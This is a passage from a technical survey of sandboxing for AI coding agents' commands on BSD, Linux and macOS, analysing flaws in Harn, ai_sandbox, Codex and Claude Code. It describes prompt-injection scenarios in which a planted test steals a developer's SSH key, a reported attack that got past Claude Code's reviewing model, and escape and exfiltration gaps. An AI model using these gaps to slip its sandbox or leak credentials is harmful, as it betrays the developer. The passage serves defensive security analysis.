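| Ruby Version Manager installer | 17,433 | 10% |
| `curl` | 31 | 16% |
| `gtar` | 11,055 | 3.3% |
| `gzip` | 724 | 2.6% |

Soleimani Jadidi and Anderson attribute the slowdown mainly to the number of intercepted calls, but that doesn't explain why `curl` slowed down more than `gtar`. The fixed time needed to start the supervisor and the time spent making network connections probably matter too. An agent's user would hardly notice a delay of this size.

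Writing the policy is a bigger problem, because the policy must list every path separately and network permissions apply to numeric addresses, which can change without notice. Leash also needed a change to FreeBSD's kernel, because a shell has to wait for the programs it starts and capability mode forbids the system calls for waiting.

The supervisor adds a risk because it has the user's full access, and a hostile program could exploit flaws in how it reads the program's messages. Synacktiv found such flaws in the message library that Casper uses.

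### Moving the translation into the kernel

Programs can bypass a preloaded library but not the kernel. Stone's *Oblivious Sandboxing with Capsicum and EBPF* therefore proposed having FreeBSD's kernel run small programs, in a format called eBPF, that rewrite system calls as they arrive. This should also work for programs built with Go.

D38351, a proposal in FreeBSD's code-review system, takes a different approach. Its author had built a launcher around libpreopen and used it to run graphical programs, but found that replacing every relevant library function was tedious and produced fragile results. The author first tried moving libpreopen's list of directories into `namei`, the kernel function that resolves paths, but found that the list itself was flawed.

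Suppose the launcher makes `/tmp/one` appear as `/usr/local` and `/tmp/two` as `/usr/local/bin`. A program that opens `/usr/local/bin/tool` gets `/tmp/two/tool`. If it first opens the directory `/usr/local` and then opens `bin/tool` relative to it, it gets `/tmp/one/bin/tool`, so the same name can lead to two different files. An eBPF program that used such a list of mappings would have the same problem.

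D38351 replaces the list with a real directory tree that contains only what the program may use. The launcher gives the kernel a descriptor for the root of that tree, and the kernel looks up all the program's ordinary paths beneath it. This is close to what val called for after the attempt with Firefox. D38351's author tested it on Helix, another text editor.

The author thought the central change was simple and safe but was much less sure about the rest. For the new lookups to be useful, FreeBSD would have to allow many more system calls in capability mode, and each would need careful testing. The prototype also did not address network access. The author conceded that a jail might be enough if the only goal was to sandbox old software. The better argument for D38351 was that it would let developers adapt a program to Capsicum gradually, while the program still used graphical toolkits and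 other libraries that open files by path.

Of these remedies, only the linker changes seem to have become part of FreeBSD. capsh and capsicumizer are separate projects, Leash ran on a modified system, and D38351 was a request for comments. In the FreeBSD forum thread *Add capsicum to jails*, a user asked for a way to apply Capsicum from outside. Another replied that Capsicum is for programs to sandbox themselves, and called his own preloading experiment "not that great".

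### Landlock and seccomp

Linux has two calls that a launcher can use more easily, because a program restricted by either one can still open files by path.

The older call, seccomp, lets a process give the kernel a filter, a small program that the kernel runs at every system call. The filter can examine the call's number and the raw values of its arguments. For example, it can stop a program from creating network connections by blocking `socket`. But it can't allow access to the developer's notes while blocking access to her SSH key, because the argument to `open` is only the memory address of the path, and the filter can't read what is stored there. The filter stays in force after `exec`, so a launcher's filter must allow `execve` or the command will never start.

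Landlock can apply different restrictions to different files. A process creates a ruleset that lists the kinds of action to control, such as reading files, writing files and making TCP connections. It then adds rules for the exceptions, such as reading and executing anything under `/usr`. Once the process calls `landlock_restrict_self`, the kernel denies every listed action that no rule allows. Actions that the ruleset doesn't list remain unrestricted.

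Without its error checks, the part of a launcher that restricts and runs a command can be this short:

```c
if (fork() == 0) {
	prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
	landlock_restrict_self(rules, 0);
	execv("/usr/bin/make", argv);
}
```

Landlock requires ordinary users to make the `prctl` call, which prevents the process from gaining privileges through setuid programs. `sudo` therefore won't work inside the sandbox. `make` and the compilers it starts inherit the rules and can never remove them. They open files by path as usual, but get a permission error if the rules don't cover the file.

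Mickaël Salaün, who created Landlock, intended it mainly for developers who want to build a sandbox into their own programs. But in *Landlock* (2024), he also lists sandbox managers and shells among its uses, since they start other programs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has used both Landlock and seccomp to restrict the programs it starts.

Landlock's developers cite Capsicum, pledge and unveil, and Apple's sandbox as inspirations. Like unveil, Landlock grants permissions to whole directories, and its restrictions are as permanent as Capsicum's. Salaün criticizes Capsicum because programs often have to be redesigned to use it, and notes that pledge relies on OpenBSD's file layout, including fixed paths such as `/etc/resolv.conf`. The Linux kernel can't rely on a fixed layout because each distribution can arrange its files differently.

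A program can also add its own Landlock rules inside a launcher's sandbox. The kernel stacks up to 16 sets of rules and permits an action only if every set allows it. On OpenBSD, by contrast, a launcher's execpromises can make a program's own pledge fail.

### What Landlock covers

Landlock began with a small set of controls and has grown since. In the kernel's documentation, also titled *Landlock*, Salaün (2026) gives the version in which each one appeared:

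| Landlock version | What a process can control |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and removing files |
| 2 | Moving files between directories, which version 1 always blocks |
| 3 | Shortening files |
| 4 | TCP connections, by port |
| 5 | Device commands sent through `ioctl` |
| 6 | Signals, and local sockets that have no path |
| 9 | Local sockets that have a path |
| 10 | UDP traffic, by port |
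| 12 | POSIX capabilities and namespaces |

The later additions close some serious gaps for coding agents. Before version 9, a command that couldn't read the developer's SSH key could still use it through her `ssh-agent`, a program that holds unlocked keys in memory. Salaün's April 2026 update proposed a fix for Linux 7.1. Before version 10, a command that couldn't use TCP could still send stolen data over UDP. Salaün's June 2026 update proposed the fix for Linux 7.2, so many machines won't have it yet. Salaün's July 2026 patches show that version 12's controls were under review that month.

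Landlock's network rules can restrict ports but not servers, so a command allowed to connect to port 443 can reach any HTTPS website, including an attacker's. Landlock also can't restrict `stat` or `chmod`. A hostile command can use `stat` to find out whether a hidden file exists, which unveil prevents. It could also use `chmod` on the developer's SSH key and the folders above it to let other users of the machine read the key.

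The rules don't apply to files that the launcher opened earlier. If a harness has its login token open and doesn't close the descriptor before `exec`, the command can read the token.

Salaün's sample code also prints an error and continues without a sandbox if the kernel doesn't support Landlock, which doesn't suit a launcher. Salaün recommends using whatever protection is available because a program's author can't know which kernel each user has. That makes sense for a trusted program that restricts itself, which would otherwise have no protection. A harness about to run an untrusted command without a sandbox should refuse to start it, or at least ask the user first.

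Finally, the kernel's default logging is suited to programs that restrict themselves. It logs the actions it denies to such a program, but stops once the program calls `exec`. If a harness's developers want to know when the sandbox blocks a command's actions, the harness has to turn on an extra logging option.

### Capsicum on Linux

Linux never adopted Capsicum, but Google's attempt to port it led to some kernel changes, including the `execveat` system call, added in Linux 3.19. On Linux, `fexecve` was a library function that found the program through a path in `/proc`, which couldn't work in capability mode. Anderson and colleagues explain that the port therefore needed a system call to execute a program from a descriptor.

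The other is `openat2`, added in Linux 5.6, which grew out of an earlier proposal from the Capsicum port. With the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, it refuses any path that leads outside a given directory, much as `openat` does in capability mode. This helps a program that handles untrusted paths, such as an archive extractor. But the program has to set the flag each time it opens a file, and a hostile program would leave it out. A launcher can't use seccomp to require the flag either, because `openat2` takes its flags from a structure in memory that the filter can't read.

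It is less clear why Linux never merged the rest. The user in *Add capsicum to jails* who replied about preloading thought that Capsicum "never took off" on Linux because it is meant for programs that sandbox themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, since Linux later accepted Landlock, which has the same main purpose. The size of the change was probably a greater obstacle, because the kernel would have had to check a descriptor's rights wherever it used the descriptor to find a file. Linux also already had seccomp filters, which could block many of the calls that capability mode forbids.

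### pledge on Linux

In 2022 the programmer Justine Tunney reimplemented pledge and unveil for Linux in Cosmopolitan, a C library for programs that run on several operating systems. Her pledge turns the promises into a seccomp filter, and her unveil uses Landlock. She also wrote a `pledge` command that runs other programs under promises and paths the user chooses, much like the command Beck had hoped to write for OpenBSD.

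The Linux version can't behave exactly like the original. Because seccomp can't read paths, the filter can't make the exceptions for particular system files that OpenBSD's kernel makes. The filter also stays in force after `exec`, so a launcher can't use execpromises to give a new program more access than the launcher has, as it could on OpenBSD. This is less flexible, but it prevents a restricted program from escaping its limits by executing another one.

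Dynamic linking is also a problem, because the linker has to open libraries and make their code executable before the program starts. Tunney's command therefore preloads a small library that applies the program's promises once the linker has finished.

llamafile, which packages a language model and the software that runs it into a single executable file, used Tunney's port to restrict itself. In its early releases, the server could no longer open files once it had started, and on Linux it could accept network connections but not make new ones. The sandbox didn't work on machines that used a graphics card to run the model. It protected the user if someone found a bug in the server, but it wasn't designed for commands that an agent runs for the model.

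### When a self-imposed restriction works from outside

A launcher can use a self-restricting call on somebody else's program if the restriction survives `exec` and the program can still run under it. The mechanisms compare as follows:

| Mechanism | Survives `exec` | Can an ordinary program run under it? |
|---|---|---|
| pledge | Only through execpromises | Yes, if the promises also cover starting up |
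| unveil | No, according to the manual | Yes, if its libraries and other files are visible |
| Capsicum | Yes | Rarely, without the linker options and a preloaded library |
| seccomp | Yes | Yes, if the filter allows the calls it needs |
| Landlock | Yes | Yes, if the rules cover its files and ports |

A launcher can't count on unveil's restrictions lasting, and few programs run under Capsicum without help. Landlock meets both conditions.

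Even with Landlock, a launcher has to grant a program all the access it will need before the program starts. A package manager might read a login token once at the start and then run installation scripts written by strangers. If the package manager restricted itself, it could give up access to the token before running the scripts. A launcher can't detect when the package manager has finished with the token, so the token has to stay readable until the last script ends.

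## Agent runtimes that use pledge and unveil

Harn, a runtime for AI agents, calls pledge and unveil on OpenBSD just before it starts a command for a model. A launcher has to apply restrictions at this point, but judging by Harn's code, neither restriction carries over into the command. BSD code for agents is rare. The other examples here are a library whose pledge function can't start a command and one developer's setup that runs whole agents in FreeBSD jails.

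### Harn and its users

burin-labs' *Harn* (2026) is a programming language with a virtual machine that runs its scripts. A developer writes a script that declares which tools a model may use, and the virtual machine calls the model, runs the tools and keeps a record. It is a harness that the developer can program. The README's sample agent has a tool called `test`, which runs a project's tests with Cargo, the build tool for the Rust language.

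Few people seem to use Harn. Its GitHub repository dates from March 2026 and had six stars and no forks by June. The README mentions two products that run Harn scripts, Burin and Harn Cloud, which are probably burin-labs' own. Zed's *Harn* page also lists it among the coding agents that people can install from inside a code editor.

The README describes sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows but doesn't mention OpenBSD, although the source code has supported it since at least May 2026.

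### From a policy to promises and paths

A Harn policy doesn't refer to pledge or unveil. It lists what a script may do, such as writing files in the workspace, and sets a level for side effects, which ranges from `none` to `network`. On OpenBSD, Harn reduces all this to whether the command may write to the workspace and whether it may use the network:

| The policy allows | Promises | Workspace permissions |
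|---|---|---|
| Neither | `stdio rpath proc exec` | `rx` |
| Writing to the workspace | The same, plus `wpath cpath dpath` | `rwcx` |
| Using the network | The same, plus `inet dns` | No change |

Every command also gets a fixed set of paths. Harn 0.8.34, from May 2026, unveils `/bin`, `/usr` and `/lib` for reading and execution, `/etc` for reading, and `/dev` for reading and writing. The list was probably written for Linux first, since OpenBSD keeps its system libraries in `/usr/lib` and normally has no `/lib`. Harn 0.8.73 keeps the same paths and promises, and lets a policy add more folders, some of them read-only. Harn was at version 0.10.138 by September, so the current code may differ.

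Harn 0.8.49 has permissive defaults. A policy that sets no side-effect level allows networking, and one that lists no capabilities allows writing. The function that compares levels also ranks any name it doesn't recognize above `network`. A developer who types `read-only` instead of `read_only` therefore gives the command network access, unless another part of Harn rejects the mistake.

### Between fork and exec

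Rust's standard library lets a program run its own code in a child process after `fork` and before `exec`. Harn uses this hook to apply the restrictions. In C, the sequence for a policy that allows writing but not networking would look like this:

```c
/* in the child process */
unveil("/usr", "rx");              /* and the other fixed paths */
unveil("/home/ana/shop", "rwcx");  /* the workspace */
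unveil(NULL, NULL);
pledge("stdio rpath proc exec wpath cpath dpath", NULL);
execvp("cargo", argv);
```

If any of these calls fails, the command doesn't start. Harn is stricter here than the Chromium port, which logs a failed pledge and continues running.

The problem is the `NULL` at the end of the pledge, which means that Harn sets no execpromises. OpenBSD then starts the new program with no pledge and no unveiled paths. The manual and the kernel source disagree about unveil only when a launcher has set execpromises, so that doubt doesn't arise here. Harn's restrictions apply to the last few instructions of its own code, and they end when Cargo begins. (Harn's commands would have a pledge if whoever started Harn had already set execpromises, because `NULL` leaves an existing setting alone.)

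This conclusion is based on reading the code and OpenBSD's rules, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. The unit tests in Harn 0.8.49 check how Harn resolves paths and selects profiles, but none runs a restricted command on OpenBSD.

The mistake is easy to make. Harn's Linux code uses the same hook to apply Landlock and seccomp, which both survive `exec`, so a developer who copied the pattern to OpenBSD would have had no reason to expect a different result. Rust programmers may not come across execpromises. One Rust library for calling pledge, listed on Lib.rs, always passes `NULL` for them because their use is "quite rare".

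### Running a test suite

Suppose a model working on the project in `/home/ana/shop` asks Harn to run the tests, under the policy above. Somebody has planted an instruction in a bug report, and the model has followed it by adding a test that reads the developer's SSH key and sends it to a server. The table compares what the restrictions would do if they reached Cargo with what seems to happen on OpenBSD:

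| The test suite tries to | If the restrictions reached it | With no execpromises |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's source | Works | Works |
| Write compiled files in the project | Works | Works |
| Run the compiler in `/usr` | Works | Works |
| Read a downloaded library in `/home/ana/.cargo` | Fails with ENOENT | Works |
| Create a temporary file in `/tmp` | Fails with ENOENT | Works |
| Lock the build directory | The kernel kills the process: no `flock` | Works |
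| Read `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Fails with ENOENT | Works |
| Connect to the attacker's server | The kernel kills the process: no `inet` | Works |

The planted test therefore succeeds. The developer's files and network have only the protection they would have if she had run `cargo test` herself.

The middle column also suggests that nobody has run a real build under these limits. Cargo locks its build directory so that two builds don't interfere, and it keeps downloaded libraries in the user's home directory by default. Compilers and tests often need `/tmp`. Under these promises and paths, an ordinary test suite would fail before it reached the planted test.

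Unveil's only lasting effect is to limit which programs Harn can start. Harn locks the path list before it calls `exec`, so it can start Cargo from `/usr/local/bin` but not a tool that the developer keeps in `/home/ana/bin`. If the model asks for a shell instead, Harn starts `/bin/sh`, which can run the same tool. The developer might mistake the earlier failure for evidence that the sandbox works.

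Even if the restrictions lasted, the test suite could still read any model providers' keys passed to Harn in environment variables, as the README recommends. This is because Harn adds variables to a command's environment without clearing the existing ones. If the policy allowed networking, the test suite could send the keys anywhere.

### Harn's own checks

Harn's built-in file functions don't depend on pledge or unveil. Before reading or writing a file for a script, Harn resolves the path and refuses if it leads outside the workspace. On OpenBSD, a model that calls Harn's `read_file` on the SSH key gets an error, but it gets the key if it runs `cat` on the same path. A hostile command could also exploit the gap between Harn's path check and its opening of the file, the same kind of gap that let programs evade systrace.

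Harn 0.8.83 also reports that the operating system's sandbox denied a command if the command fails and its error messages contain "permission denied" or "operation not permitted". Ordinary file permissions produce the same messages, so Harn could report a sandbox violation when a test tried to open a file belonging to the superuser on OpenBSD, where no sandbox was in force. If unveil were working, Harn would miss many real violations, because a hidden file produces "no such file or directory", which Harn doesn't check for.

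A developer can request the `os_hardened` profile, which is supposed to stop commands from starting when the system has no sandbox. It wouldn't help on OpenBSD, because Harn's code always reports that the sandbox is available there. On FreeBSD, Harn correctly reports that it has no sandbox, but in version 0.8.49 the FreeBSD code returns the command unchanged without checking the profile. The command therefore seems to run unrestricted there too, contrary to the README.

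### What a repair would take

burin-labs could pass the promises as pledge's second argument as well. Cargo would then start with a pledge and couldn't connect to the attacker's server, but it would also need `flock`, and other build tools would probably need more promises.

The path restrictions are harder to fix, because it is unclear whether they would then carry over to the test suite. If they did, Harn would have to add `/tmp` and the library folder to its list. If they didn't, `rpath` would let the test suite read the SSH key. The test suite couldn't send the key over the network, but it could copy it into a project file that the developer later publishes.

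Restrictions that do last can cause a different problem, which burin-labs had to fix on macOS. Rust developers often use `sccache`, a background program that stores compiled code for all of a user's projects. If a sandboxed build was the first to start it, `sccache` inherited the sandbox and kept running after the build ended. Every later build on the machine failed, including builds outside the sandbox. Harn now configures Cargo not to use such programs in sandboxed builds. The same could happen on OpenBSD if Harn set execpromises, since a background program would inherit them.

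Even a correct sandbox would cover only the commands that go through it. According to the comments in Harn 0.8.55, applications that include Harn have to start every process through Harn's own functions, or the policy doesn't apply.

### ai_sandbox

The Rust library ai_sandbox has a module for both BSD systems, *FreeBSD/OpenBSD Sandbox Implementation*, but it restricts even less than Harn does. For FreeBSD, the module offers three Capsicum levels, `Disabled`, `Basic` and `Strict`. It declares `cap_enter` but never calls it. At the `Basic` and `Strict` levels, it sets the environment variable `CAPSICUM_ENABLED`, which a hostile command can ignore, and starts the command normally. According to a comment, a "capsicum-enabled loader or wrapper" would enforce the restrictions, but the module doesn't contain one.

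Actually calling `cap_enter` at that point wouldn't have been enough either, because most programs can't start in capability mode without the linker options and preloaded library that Anderson and colleagues describe.

The OpenBSD half calls pledge in the harness, before creating the child process. If the call succeeded, the harness could never start this command or any later one, because the module builds its promises from a policy and never includes `proc` or `exec`. If the policy didn't allow network access, the harness also couldn't contact a model provider. Adding `proc` and `exec` wouldn't be enough to run commands, because the module sets the execpromises to an empty string, and OpenBSD would kill nearly any program started under them.

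On an up-to-date OpenBSD system, the module's function stops before that point. Its default promises include `tmppath`, which OpenBSD removed in 2026, so pledge returns an error.

It isn't clear whether any other part of ai_sandbox calls this code. Within the module, only the tests use it, and they check the text of the promises and the names of the levels without running a command. The module seems unfinished, since its first line of code turns off compiler warnings about unused functions, which would be unnecessary if something called all of them.

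### Coding agents in FreeBSD jails

On FreeBSD, one developer has avoided these problems by restricting the agent as a whole. wal.sh's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents with FreeBSD Jails* describes the setup, which uses two small computers costing about $340 in total. The developer works on one, which holds the important credentials. Agents such as Claude Code run on the other, each in its own jail with its own GitHub token. The developer can log in to the agents' machine, but that machine has no key for logging in to the developer's.

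The author uses a second machine mainly because containers usually run on the developer's own computer, close to her keys and browser sessions. A rented virtual machine would avoid this, but would respond more slowly and cost about $25 a month.

Jails also let the author run Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off its requests for confirmation. The author relies on the jail as the permission boundary instead. If an agent deletes everything it can reach, it destroys one jail, which the author can restore from a snapshot.

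Claude Code runs in the jail without changes, and its commands can open files by path as usual. The practical difficulties came from ordinary differences between systems. For instance, Claude Code wouldn't start without the bash shell, and many projects needed GNU `make`.

On FreeBSD 14.3, the author checked that an agent couldn't see the host's processes, its home directories or the other jails. The network limits look weaker, because the published firewall rules let the jails reach any server on ports 22, 80 and 443, even though one table limits the jails to code-hosting sites and package servers. An injected command could therefore send the jail's GitHub token and Claude login to an attacker's website.

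Even the limit on ports may not work, because FreeBSD's firewall replaces the jail's address with the host's before it filters outgoing traffic, and another rule lets the host's address connect anywhere. The author lists blocked ports among the verified properties, but the published test script doesn't try to connect to one. The rules also don't block connections from the agents' machine to the developer's, so the one-way barrier depends on the missing key and on any firewall the developer's machine has.

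wal.sh cites a 2025 audit that found about 50 kernel flaws through which a program could escape a jail, and therefore treats the barrier between the two machines as the main protection. This makes the gap in the published rules more important.

wal.sh's later guide, *Practical Agent Sandbox Configurations*, proposes stricter rules for FreeBSD 15.0. Jails could reach only named sites and a proxy, which would hold the model provider's key so that the agent never sees it. The rules follow from an argument in wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures* that hiding files is not enough if a process can still connect anywhere. But the guide marks the firewall rules, resource limits and jail-creation commands as taken from documentation and not yet run in production. It also includes a separate manual step that copies a Claude login into the jail, which partly defeats the purpose of the proxy.

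Other agent sandboxes do not support the BSDs. Kastellan, a library for restricting agents' tools, supports Linux and macOS, with virtual machines as an option. Kernex, a similar library, prints a warning on systems other than Linux and macOS and runs the command without a sandbox. More BSD setups may exist, particularly private ones, but the public examples are few and recent. Of these, only the jails have a record of being tested on a running system.

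## What mainstream coding agents use instead, and why

OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code have far more users than Harn, and neither uses pledge, unveil or Capsicum. Both can restrict the commands they run on macOS and Linux, using tools that work on unmodified programs. Developers can install both agents on FreeBSD, but neither vendor documents a sandbox for that system.

### The limits a developer chooses

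Codex has two settings. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to ask the developer first. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three modes:

| Mode | What Codex can do without asking |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | Read files |
| `workspace-write` | Also run commands and change files in the workspace |
| `danger-full-access` | Run commands with no sandbox |

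Codex recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In this mode, commands can write to the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`, but can't use the network. The `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders inside the workspace stay read-only.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the developer types `/sandbox` or changes a setting, according to Anthropic. Once it is on, commands can write to the working folder and a temporary folder, and they can reach only approved internet hosts. The list of protected files is longer than Codex's and includes Git hooks, shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings, because a command that edited them could give itself more access later.

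Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, differs mainly in its defaults. Its macOS sandbox is on by default and allows connections to a list of trusted hosts, according to *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a white paper from the security firm NCC Group.

Suppose the project in `/home/ana/shop` contains the planted test from the Harn example, which tries to steal the developer's SSH key. Under each agent's default limits, the test suite could do the following:

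| The test suite tries to | Codex in `workspace-write` | Claude Code, sandbox off | Claude Code, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write compiled files in the project | Works | Works | Works |
| Add a Git hook to the project | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Save a library in `/home/ana/.cargo` | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Read `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Works | Works | Works |
| Connect to the attacker's server | Fails | Works | Waits for approval |

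Both sandboxes let the test read the key and rely on the network limit to keep it on the machine, which is weaker than hiding it. The test could print the key, and the harness would send that output to the model. Injected text might then lead the model to pass the key to Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which runs outside the sandbox under separate permission rules. Developers can hide the key in both agents, but they have to add the rule themselves. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to block.

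With the sandbox off, Claude Code relies on approval prompts. A developer asked to approve `cargo test` sees an ordinary command and learns nothing about the planted test. People also stop reading these prompts when they get too many, which Plaskett gives as one reason vendors added sandboxes.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews actions instead. Willison (2026), in *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, recounts security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that one attack got past this review 80 percent of the time. In the attack, Claude Code unpacked an archive, then ran code that imported a standard Python module. The import also loaded a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious process and tried to stop it, but the reviewing model blocked the command. A sandbox would have limited what the malicious file could do, regardless of the reviewing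 model's output.

### What the sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. It doesn't cover the built-in tools that read and edit files, or its hooks and local tool servers, which have the developer's full access. A sandbox rule against reading the SSH key stops `cat` but not the built-in `Read` tool, which needs its own permission rule. Harn has the opposite gap on OpenBSD.

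A developer can run all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the package that also provides the command sandbox. The same limits then apply to the harness and the commands it runs.

Plaskett found that Codex, Claude Code and Cursor can all run a command outside the sandbox. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model may request a retry without the sandbox. The developer normally has to approve the retry, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the unsandboxed retry. A rule that she added to avoid prompts for `cargo test` could therefore let the planted test run outside the sandbox. Anthropic provides a setting that turns these retries off.

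Companies can also set the limits centrally for all their developers. OpenAI says security teams need this to decide what an agent may access and when a person must approve an action.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is macOS's built-in sandbox, which Chromium was already using in 2010. Its command-line program, `sandbox-exec`, takes a profile and a command and runs the command under the profile. A much simplified profile for Codex's `workspace-write` mode might look like this:

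```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process*)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop/.git"))
```

Each rule can specify a type of operation, as pledge does, and a path, as unveil does. The profile denies anything that no rule allows, so it needs no separate rule to block the network. A working profile must also allow many system services that ordinary programs use.

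Codex generates the profile from the sandbox mode and passes it to `sandbox-exec` with the `-p` option. Claude Code also uses `sandbox-exec`, and the copy of its profile in Plaskett's white paper is about 20 pages long. Anderson objected to this kind of long, separate policy. Here the vendor maintains it, but few developers are likely to read it all to check for mistakes.

### From a tool call to a restricted process

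On Linux, Codex used Landlock and seccomp in August 2025, according to *Platform sandboxing details* (2025). Since version 0.115, it has used seccomp with bubblewrap, a program that uses Linux namespaces to give a command its own view of the file system, other processes and the network.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the change, but the need to keep `.git` read-only may be one reason. A Landlock rule that allows writing to a folder also covers everything beneath it, and no other rule can make an exception. Bubblewrap can make the workspace writable and then mount the `.git` folder inside it as read-only.

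Suppose the model asks Codex to run `cargo test` in `/home/ana/shop`. On Linux, the command goes through these steps:

1. Codex checks its two settings. The `workspace-write` mode permits the command, so Codex doesn't ask the developer.
2. Codex starts a helper called `codex-linux-sandbox`. According to Mintlify, this can be the Codex program itself, which acts as the helper when it runs under that name.
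3. The helper starts bubblewrap. As Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* describes, bubblewrap makes the whole file system read-only, then makes the workspace writable, and finally makes `.git` read-only again. It also gives the command a network with no connections.
4. A process inside this view makes the `prctl` call that Landlock also requires, and then installs a seccomp filter on itself.
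5. That process executes `cargo`, which inherits all the restrictions.

The policy that Codex applies in step 4 is external, because OpenAI and the developer choose the limits, not Cargo's authors. But `prctl` and the seccomp call restrict the process that makes them, as `pledge` does. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, which quotes Codex's source code, notes that the process can't reverse the `prctl` call.

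Harn makes its calls just before `exec`, as Codex does, but Codex's restrictions carry over to the test suite. On macOS, `sandbox-exec` similarly applies the profile to its own process before executing the command.

OpenOxide reports that Codex keeps its Landlock code as a backup for machines without bubblewrap. (Vaughan describes it as a backup for kernels older than 5.13 as well, but Landlock first appeared in that version.)

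Bubblewrap can fail on systems that don't let ordinary users create namespaces, which Ubuntu 24.04 blocks by default. OpenAI suggests turning that restriction off for the whole machine, while Anthropic suggests exempting only bubblewrap. Anthropic's advice is safer because it still keeps every other program from reaching the kernel code behind namespaces.

### Network access by host name

Claude Code's sandbox can allow connections to some servers and block others, which Landlock and pledge can't. Commands have no direct access to the internet and must use a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards their connections. On Linux, a relay program, `socat`, carries traffic from the isolated network to the proxy. On macOS, the Seatbelt profile blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

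The proxy checks each host name against an allowlist that starts empty. The first time Cargo tries to contact its package server, Claude Code prompts the developer to allow or deny the connection. Programs that don't use the usual proxy settings, such as plain `ssh`, can't connect.

By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check a connection's destination but not its contents. If the developer has allowed `github.com`, the planted test could upload her SSH key to an attacker's repository there. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy also allows hosts that aren't on the list unless a stricter setting is on, so an unattended agent needs that setting.

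Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real login token. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the token only in requests to approved hosts, so a planted test that steals the placeholder gets nothing useful. To do this, the proxy must decrypt traffic, a feature Anthropic still calls experimental.

Codex also has a proxy, but it is off by default. If a developer sets `network_access = true` so that Cargo can download a library, the test suite gets unrestricted internet access too, unless she also turns on `network_proxy`. When the proxy is on, the macOS sandbox profile permits connections only to the proxy's local ports, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (2026).

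### Agents on FreeBSD and OpenBSD

| Agent | System | How it runs | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | FreeBSD | Official Linux program, through a compatibility layer | Apparently none |
| Claude Code 2.1.110 | FreeBSD | Older JavaScript version, through Node | None |
| Codex | FreeBSD | Native program built from source | None documented |
| Claude Code | OpenBSD | No official version | – |
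| Codex | OpenBSD | The source includes a fix for building it | None documented |

FreeBSD's Claude Code package contains Anthropic's closed-source Linux program, as FreshPorts' *claude-code* (2025) records. It runs through the Linuxulator, which lets Linux programs run on FreeBSD's kernel. The package had reached version 2.1.261 by September 2026. FreshPorts' *claude-code-legacy* (2026) lists a separate package that contains the last version FreeBSD could run through Node and receives no new features.

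Anthropic's installer won't run on FreeBSD. In the FreeBSD forum thread *Folks*, one user explains how to get around this with a fake `uname` command that identifies the system as Linux.

A FreeBSD developer who turns on Claude Code's sandbox probably gets no protection. The current package doesn't install bubblewrap or `socat`, and when a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. Installing bubblewrap probably wouldn't help, because it needs Linux namespaces and the Linuxulator, FreeBSD's Linux compatibility layer, supports only some Linux features. The package's maintainer added it in June 2026 and marked it as broken the next day because some of those features were missing.

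The older JavaScript version fails for a simpler reason. According to an error message in zhanghandong's book, which quotes a reconstruction of Claude Code's source, sandboxing works only on macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux. Anthropic's documentation confirms that Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed on unsupported systems.

A developer can set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to make Claude Code exit when its sandbox is unavailable, instead of running without one. On FreeBSD this would probably keep Claude Code from starting, but the developer would know that she had no sandbox.

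Codex runs on FreeBSD without the Linuxulator. Tagato (2025) had packaged version 0.42.0 as the port *misc/codex* by September 2025. Two months later, Tagato removed most of the port's patches because OpenAI had accepted a fix for building Codex on FreeBSD and OpenBSD. A copy of Codex's history in *Agent IDE*, a project based on Codex, dates the fix to 17 November.

The fix also makes Codex turn off core dumps, which could expose the contents of its memory, and clear environment variables whose names begin with `LD_`. Tagato's earlier patch had also kept debuggers from attaching to Codex. These measures protect Codex itself but don't restrict the commands it starts.

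Clearing the `LD_` variables also makes it harder to put Codex under Capsicum from outside. Anderson and colleagues' launcher relies on two of these variables, so if Codex removed them at startup, `cat` and `cargo` would fail.

OpenAI documents Codex's sandboxes for macOS, Linux and Windows, but not whether Codex on FreeBSD runs commands unrestricted, asks before each one or refuses to run them. A developer can test this by having Codex create a file outside the workspace and checking whether it succeeds without asking. Until then, it is safest to assume that Codex has no sandbox on FreeBSD.

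OpenBSD has no Linuxulator, so Claude Code's official program can't run there. The accepted fix brings Codex closer to running, but it's unclear whether OpenBSD has a Codex package.

### Requests from FreeBSD users

Neither vendor appears to have explained publicly why its agent doesn't use pledge, unveil or Capsicum. The known requests from FreeBSD users are about getting Claude Code to run at all.

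A FreeBSD user, sgharms, asked Anthropic to support FreeBSD in its installer. Anthropic closed the request, and sgharms suspected this was because too few people had asked. The discussion continued, and *Folks* quotes two replies from Anthropic. One gives a setting that made Claude Code work under the Linuxulator from version 2.1.101. The other explains that a native version would need Bun, the JavaScript system Anthropic builds Claude Code on, and that porting Bun to FreeBSD is "nontrivial to get right".

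One user took this as a refusal to support FreeBSD. But Anthropic had also written that it would like a native version in the future, so the replies suggest low priority more than opposition.

### Programs built for other systems

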